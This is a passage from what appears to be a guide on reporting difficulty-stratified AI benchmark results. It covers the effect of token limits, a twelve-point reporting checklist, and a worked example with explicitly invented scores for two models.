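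All of these quantities depend on how much computation the tester allows. Raising the limit on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 points on average, and raising it from 1 million to 10 million on FrontierMath added about the same. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit added 0.3 points. If a developer raises the limit between two models, scores on hard items can rise from near zero and produce an apparent jump even if the newer model is no better.

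### What to report

A stratified result is easy to check if the report includes the following:

1. The benchmark version, the number of items, and any items removed, with reasons.
2. The source of the difficulty ratings, the cut points, and any models whose results helped set them.
3. The number of items in each group and, if items are related, the number of clusters.
4. The number of runs per item, the token limit, the number of attempts and any feedback the model receives.
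5. Each group's score with its standard error, and the guessing level for multiple-choice items.
6. Paired differences between models, with their standard errors.
7. The total under the benchmark's own mix and at least one other stated weighting, with the tipping point if the order changes.
8. How many groups and pairs of models the analysts examined, which they chose in advance, and how they corrected for the rest.
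9. Which groups are saturated or at the floor.
10. Reach and reliability, if there are repeated runs.
11. The results of a split-half check, and of a test for extra gains on hard items if the report claims any.
12. The response matrix, or a link to it.

The example below shows a full set of invented results for models A and B from the start of this section. The benchmark has 500 independent items that require written answers, so guessing does not affect the scores. The analysts chose the groups in advance, using human completion times to separate easy items from hard ones. The saturated group contains the easy items that three older models all solved. A and B answered every item four times under the same token limit. Standard errors are in parentheses.

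| Group | Items | Model A | Model B | A minus B | Reach, A / B | Reliability, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 150 | 99.0% (0.4) | 99.0% (0.4) | 0.0 (0.6) | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Other easy items | 300 | 93.0% (1.2) | 85.5% (1.7) | +7.5 (1.7) | 95% / 90% | 97% / 94% |
| Hard | 50 | 20.0% (5.1) | 40.0% (4.7) | −20.0 (5.8) | 24% / 60% | 79% / 63% |
| **Total, benchmark's own mix** | 500 | 87.5% (0.9) | 85.0% (1.1) | +2.5 (1.2) | | |
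| **Total, half the weight on hard items** | 500 | 57.5% (2.6) | 65.0% (2.4) | −7.5 (2.9) | | |

The difference between A and B is statistically significant under both weightings, but the leader changes. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.1 to 4.9 points with the benchmark's own mix, and −13.3 to −1.7 points when hard items get half the weight. The last two columns show that B does better on hard items because it can solve more of them. It solves 30 of the 50 at least twice, compared with 12 for A, but succeeds less consistently on the ones it can solve.
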